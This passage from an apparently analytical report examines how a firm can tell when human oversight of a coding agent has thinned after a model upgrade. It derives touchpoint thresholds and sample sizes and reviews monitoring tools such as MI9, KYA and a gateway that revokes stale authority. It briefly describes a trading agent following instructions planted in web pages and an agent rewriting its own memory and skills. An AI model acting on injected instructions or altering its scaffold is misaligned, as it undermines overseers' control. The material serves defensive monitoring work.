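Shajari distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies. The record of an agent's test can be genuine and unexpired but no longer support a claim, because the agent or its surroundings have changed since the test. The billing firm's records of the old model are valid in this sense. They are the right baseline for the new model, but they can't show that developers follow the new model's work.

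Comparisons also have to be between similar tasks. Suppose developers respond to the new model, with its four-hour horizon, by giving it 16-hour tasks. Each task then involves 2.77 conditional touchpoints and one approval, as the four-hour tasks did with the old model. The average is unchanged, but each touchpoint now covers 4.2 hours of work instead of 1.06. The 70% rule doesn't reveal the change either, since 70% of a 16-hour task is more than 11 hours of possibly wasted work.

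The firm can deal with this by keeping separate baselines for, say, tasks of under two hours, two to six hours, and six to ten hours, and for new and experienced developers. If it wants a single figure, it should combine the groups in the proportions they had at the baseline, so that hiring newcomers or assigning more small tasks doesn't change the figure. A 16-hour task fits none of these groups. The safety case never covered such tasks, so the firm should treat them as a new use of the agent and assess them separately.

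### Setting the threshold

If a task brings m conditional touchpoints on average, the chance that none has happened by the 70% point is exp(−0.7m) under the constant-hazard model. The firm's claim allows this in at most a quarter of tasks, so

exp(−0.7m) = 1/4, which gives m = ln 4 / 0.7 ≈ 1.98.

Adding the merge approval puts the threshold at about 3.0 touchpoints per task. The firm might also want an earlier warning, for example at 3.4.

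| Average touchpoints per four-hour task | Tasks nobody has looked at by the 70% point | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (baseline) | 14% | None |
| 3.4 | 19% | Look closer |
| 3.0 | 25% | Restrict the agent and reassess the claim |
| 1.7 (expected with the new model) | 62% | Restrict the agent and reassess the claim |

The figure of one quarter depends on how much risk a firm will accept, and another firm could reasonably choose a different one. Shajari's trading prototype, for example, applied two policies to the same evidence about an agent. After the market changed, the cautious policy withdrew the agent's right to place live orders, while the more tolerant one still allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

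### How many tasks the alarm needs

The time it takes to notice a fall depends on how much the counts vary. The simplest assumption is that they follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a steady average rate and has a variance equal to its mean. Suppose the firm accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from λ₀ to λ₁. It then needs about

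n = (1.645√λ₀ + 0.842√λ₁)² / (λ₀ − λ₁)²

tasks. For a 10% fall, from 3.8 to 3.42, this comes to about 157. A team that completes 20 tasks a week would need eight weeks.

With a variance five times the mean, as assumed for the trial of the two models, the firm needs about 785 tasks, or nine months. The formula also assumes the baseline is known exactly. If the firm has to estimate it from an equal number of earlier tasks, it needs about 309 from each period even with Poisson counts. The billing firm's merge approval, however, happens exactly once per task, so it doesn't vary. If only the other 2.8 touchpoints follow a Poisson distribution, 114 tasks are enough to detect the same fall.

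The firm expects its upgrade to cause a change far larger than 10%. It could detect a fall from 3.8 to 1.7 within about five tasks if the counts were Poisson, and within about 20 if they varied five times as much. The firm could therefore catch the new model's main effect in about the first week, but it would need much longer to confirm a gradual loss of attention over the following months.

The longest runs, which feature in Anthropic's study, would be a poor trigger for a firm this size. On average, one session in 1,000 lasts longer than the 99.9th percentile. Even if nothing has changed, the next 1,000 sessions have about a 37% chance of including no run that long and about a 26% chance of including two or more. By the same approximation, the firm would need roughly 8,000 sessions to detect that such runs had become twice as common, which would take almost eight years at 20 sessions a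 week. A vendor with millions of sessions can track the longest runs, but the billing firm is better off tracking averages.

### Why significance is the wrong threshold

Whether a fall in touchpoints is statistically significant depends on the number of tasks as well as the size of the fall, so significance alone would be a poor trigger, though simpler than using the safety case. A large company with 100,000 tasks could detect a fall of 0.4%, which is too small to matter, and would be reassessing constantly. A small team might average 2.8 touchpoints over five tasks, down from 3.8 and below the threshold of 3.0, and find that the fall was not significant. It would then keep relying on a claim that had probably become false.

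Repeated testing adds false alarms. If the firm tests at the 5% level every week, an unchanged agent has a 93% chance of triggering at least one alarm within a year. Comparing the agent's monthly average with 3.0 produces far fewer false alarms. With 80 tasks a month and Poisson counts, an unchanged agent would almost never average below 3.0 by chance. Even with five times the variance, it would do so in only about one month in 20.

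Statistics are still useful for deciding how far to trust an average. Since the firm claims in its safety case that developers look at the work in time, it should have to show that the average is above 3.0, instead of waiting for proof that it has fallen below. If the new model's average were 3.8, about 17 tasks would normally be enough to rule out a true average below 3.0 with 95% confidence, or about 80 with the larger variance. Until the firm has shown this, it could ask a developer to look at every task partway through.

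### Deciding the response in advance

If the average falls below 3.4, the firm might plan to have someone read a sample of complete runs to find out why developers step in less often. If it falls below 3.0, the agent would have to show a developer its approach and first edits on every four-hour task. This configured touchpoint would replace the conditional ones that were lost. Meanwhile, the firm would reassess the claim. It could well keep the new model and change the safety case, for example by relying on tests the agent didn't write.

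Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents while they run, propose four responses of increasing severity:

- The agent carries on, but the monitor collects more information and a human checks high-risk decisions.
- The agent finishes its current task but can't plan another until somebody has reviewed it.
- The agent loses some of its tools, or gets versions that can read but not write.
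- The agent moves to an isolated environment, where its tools return realistic results but have no effect outside.

They keep emergency shutdown for critical violations, because stopping an agent halfway can itself cause harm. A trading agent stopped halfway might leave the bank exposed to a loss it was about to hedge. The mildest response suits the billing firm best, because fewer touchpoints are not a sign that the agent has done anything wrong, and taking away its tools would not help developers follow its work.

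A restriction also has to apply to work already under way. In Shajari's design, every approved action carries a number identifying the authority the agent had when it got approval. When the agent's authority changes, the number goes up, and a gateway blocks actions with the old number. In a test, the gateway stopped an order with an old number before it reached a simulated broker. At the billing firm, a task that began the day before the restriction should get the extra check before it ends.

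The plan would fail if it produced too many alarms. In Quadri's example, a company has 200 agents, and its monitoring software suggests five to ten changes a week to the risk scoring for each agent. The company then has 1,000 to 2,000 decisions to make a week, and Quadri expects strong pressure to approve the small ones automatically. The software doesn't allow automatic approval by default, and customers can make its standard risk weights stricter but not looser. The billing firm could adopt a similar rule for its threshold of 3.0, letting anyone responsible raise it but requiring a new assessment to lower it.

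American medical device regulation offers a precedent for settling such matters early. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the maker of an AI-based device describes in advance the changes it may make. Quadri notes that a change outside the plan requires a new submission. A firm could likewise state the range of expected human involvement that its safety case covers.

### Comparing behavior with a baseline for each goal

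Wang and colleagues, most of them at Barclays, designed *MI9* to detect when an agent's behavior changes but its goal does not. It records the agent's plans, its tool use, and its interactions with people and other agents. These interactions include escalations to a human, so the same records could also provide a count of conditional touchpoints. *MI9* keeps a separate baseline for each goal because an agent that writes documentation behaves differently from one that corrects invoices.

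To compare recent events with the baseline, it uses a statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the baseline share of each kind of event, Q the recent share, and M the average of the two. The divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no kind of event in common. For figures such as response times, *MI9* uses a different test of whether two samples come from the same population.

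Suppose 10% of the billing agent's events used to be requests for help, and with the new model only 3% are. If all other events are counted as one kind, the divergence is 0.015. Now suppose instead that the agent's events used to be split equally between reading code and running tests, and with the new model 30% are reading and 70% are testing. The divergence is then 0.030. It is twice as large for a harmless change in working style as for the loss of more than two-thirds of the requests for help, so the firm would need to track those requests separately.

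*MI9* bases its alarm thresholds on how much the agent's behavior has varied in the past. The firm can then see whether a change is unusual, but not whether it makes a claim in the safety case false. Keeping a separate baseline for each goal may also hide the growth of tasks. If developers move from correcting single charges to asking for a rewrite of all plan changes, the software might classify the rewrite as a new goal and start a new baseline for it.

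The published results come entirely from simulation. Wang and colleagues used one language model to invent 1,033 scenarios containing violations such as skipped approvals, and used language models to produce the monitoring logs and judge them. The framework detected 99.81% of the violations, compared with 93.98% for a combination of two widely used open-source tools, OpenTelemetry and Open Policy Agent. These scores are for all the parts of *MI9* together, so they don't show how well drift detection works alone. Since the task was to find planted violations, they also provide little information about an agent that breaks no rules and simply needs less help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing in live use.

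### Comparing declared with actual human involvement

Quadri's KYA, the software that fingerprints an agent's approved definition, also checks behavior in a way that comes closer to addressing the billing firm's problem. For every run, it records the mode of human involvement declared in the configuration and the mode the run actually followed. If the two regularly differ, it flags the agent. Quadri's example is an agent declared as "hybrid" that works autonomously 90% of the time. Quadri regards this as a possible breach of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, even though the software has no bug.

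This compares permitted and realized autonomy directly but coarsely. At the billing firm, a developer still approves every merge after the upgrade, so each run would probably match its declared mode, even though the developers now see the work only at the end. To catch the change, the firm would have to declare something more specific, such as how many times a developer normally steps in.

Quadri also lists kinds of drift that the software's drift detector can't catch. One is a change in behavior when the prompt stays the same but the provider supplies a new version of the model, as happens when an alias moves. The comparison of modes might catch some of the effects, but only if they were large enough to change the mode.

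Quadri works for Veldt Labs, which publishes the software. The reported tests mostly check that the software runs correctly with four kinds of database and responds to attacks. For instance, it blocked or flagged 89% of 1,200 hostile prompts. Those results don't show how often the comparison of modes would catch a real loss of oversight or raise a false alarm.

### Connecting behavior to a claim and a response

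Shajari's framework is the most explicit about how a measurement leads to a decision. Observations provide evidence for claims, and a policy determines what the agent may do based on which claims still have support. In one example, a monitor finds that a trading agent increasingly follows instructions in web pages it has retrieved, in conflict with its task, although its model, tools, login details and market have not changed. The claim that the agent's context is sound loses support, so the agent may no longer trade live by itself. It may still continue its analysis and propose orders of up to $1,000 for human approval.

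This has every part of a behavior-based trigger, but Shajari did not test it. In the prototype's main test of an unchanged agent, the model, prompt and tools stayed fixed while the simulated market moved into conditions that the agent's earlier evaluation had not covered. The software stopped letting the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 alone and let it only propose practice orders of up to $1,000. It restored the agent's authority when normal conditions returned. When a control test changed a dashboard's color theme, the software correctly did nothing. These tests show that, in one simulated setting, the software can adjust an agent's authority based on evidence once someone has specified how. They don't show that a monitor can recognize a change in behavior reliably enough to trigger an adjustment.

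Research on keeping evidence current is scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by their main concern. It assigns 105 to the agent's behavior and only 14 to temporal validity, meaning whether evidence still holds as an agent's memory, software and working conditions change. One person screened the papers, and the counts don't measure the papers' quality, but the gap is too wide for a few misclassified papers to explain. The paper argues that validation should continue after deployment and that developers should refresh their evidence as the system changes.

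### Why monitors can miss an improvement

Most monitoring of this kind is designed to detect an agent that is getting worse or is under attack. Because the billing firm's agent is improving, its rising share of tasks completed without help would look like good news on an ordinary dashboard, even though most tasks would now pass the 70% point before any developer had looked at them.

The KYA software, for example, measures misbehavior by counting events such as refused tool calls, attempts to use unapproved tools, and data leaks. For each kind of event, it adds w × log₂(1 + c) to the agent's risk score, where c is the number of events in the past day and w is a weight. Suppose the old billing agent made seven refused tool calls a day and the new one makes one. The logarithm falls from 3 to 1, so this part of the risk score drops by two-thirds. This part of the score also doesn't rise when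 developers stop seeing the agent's work.

Shajari, like Zhang and Zhang, would also let favorable evidence expand an agent's authority up to a set ceiling, though Shajari did not test this part. If the billing firm used such a rule and tracked only the agent's performance, it could loosen permissions just as its developers were losing track of what the agent was doing. Shajari's framework can include information about human supervision, so the firm could prevent this by also requiring adequate supervision before it expands the agent's authority.

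Shajari also considers a trading agent that becomes more capable by rewriting its own memory and order-handling skills after practice trading. The evaluation of its earlier version no longer applies, so the policy may require human approval for live orders until somebody evaluates the new version. This is the right response to an improvement, but it depends on the software detecting a change in the agent's scaffold, so it would not help if the scaffold stayed the same.

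*MI9*'s statistic is as sensitive to a fall in requests for help as to a rise, because the divergence between 10% and 3% is the same whichever came first. The difficulty is more likely to come from the person who reads the alert. Someone who expects signs of attack or malfunction may see that the agent asks fewer questions and succeeds more often, and close the alert as harmless.

The firm can reduce this risk if its plan requires a response to a fall in touchpoints even when success rates are rising. The firm also needs at least one measure of how well people notice mistakes. For example, it can occasionally insert a known fault into a finished change, see whether the reviewer catches it, and remove it before the merge. If reviewers caught half of these faults when the firm assessed the agent, about 23 planted faults would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall to a quarter. Developers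 should know that the firm does this, but not which changes it has altered. The faults must also resemble the current model's mistakes. If they copy the old model's cruder mistakes, reviewers may catch most of them and still miss the new model's.
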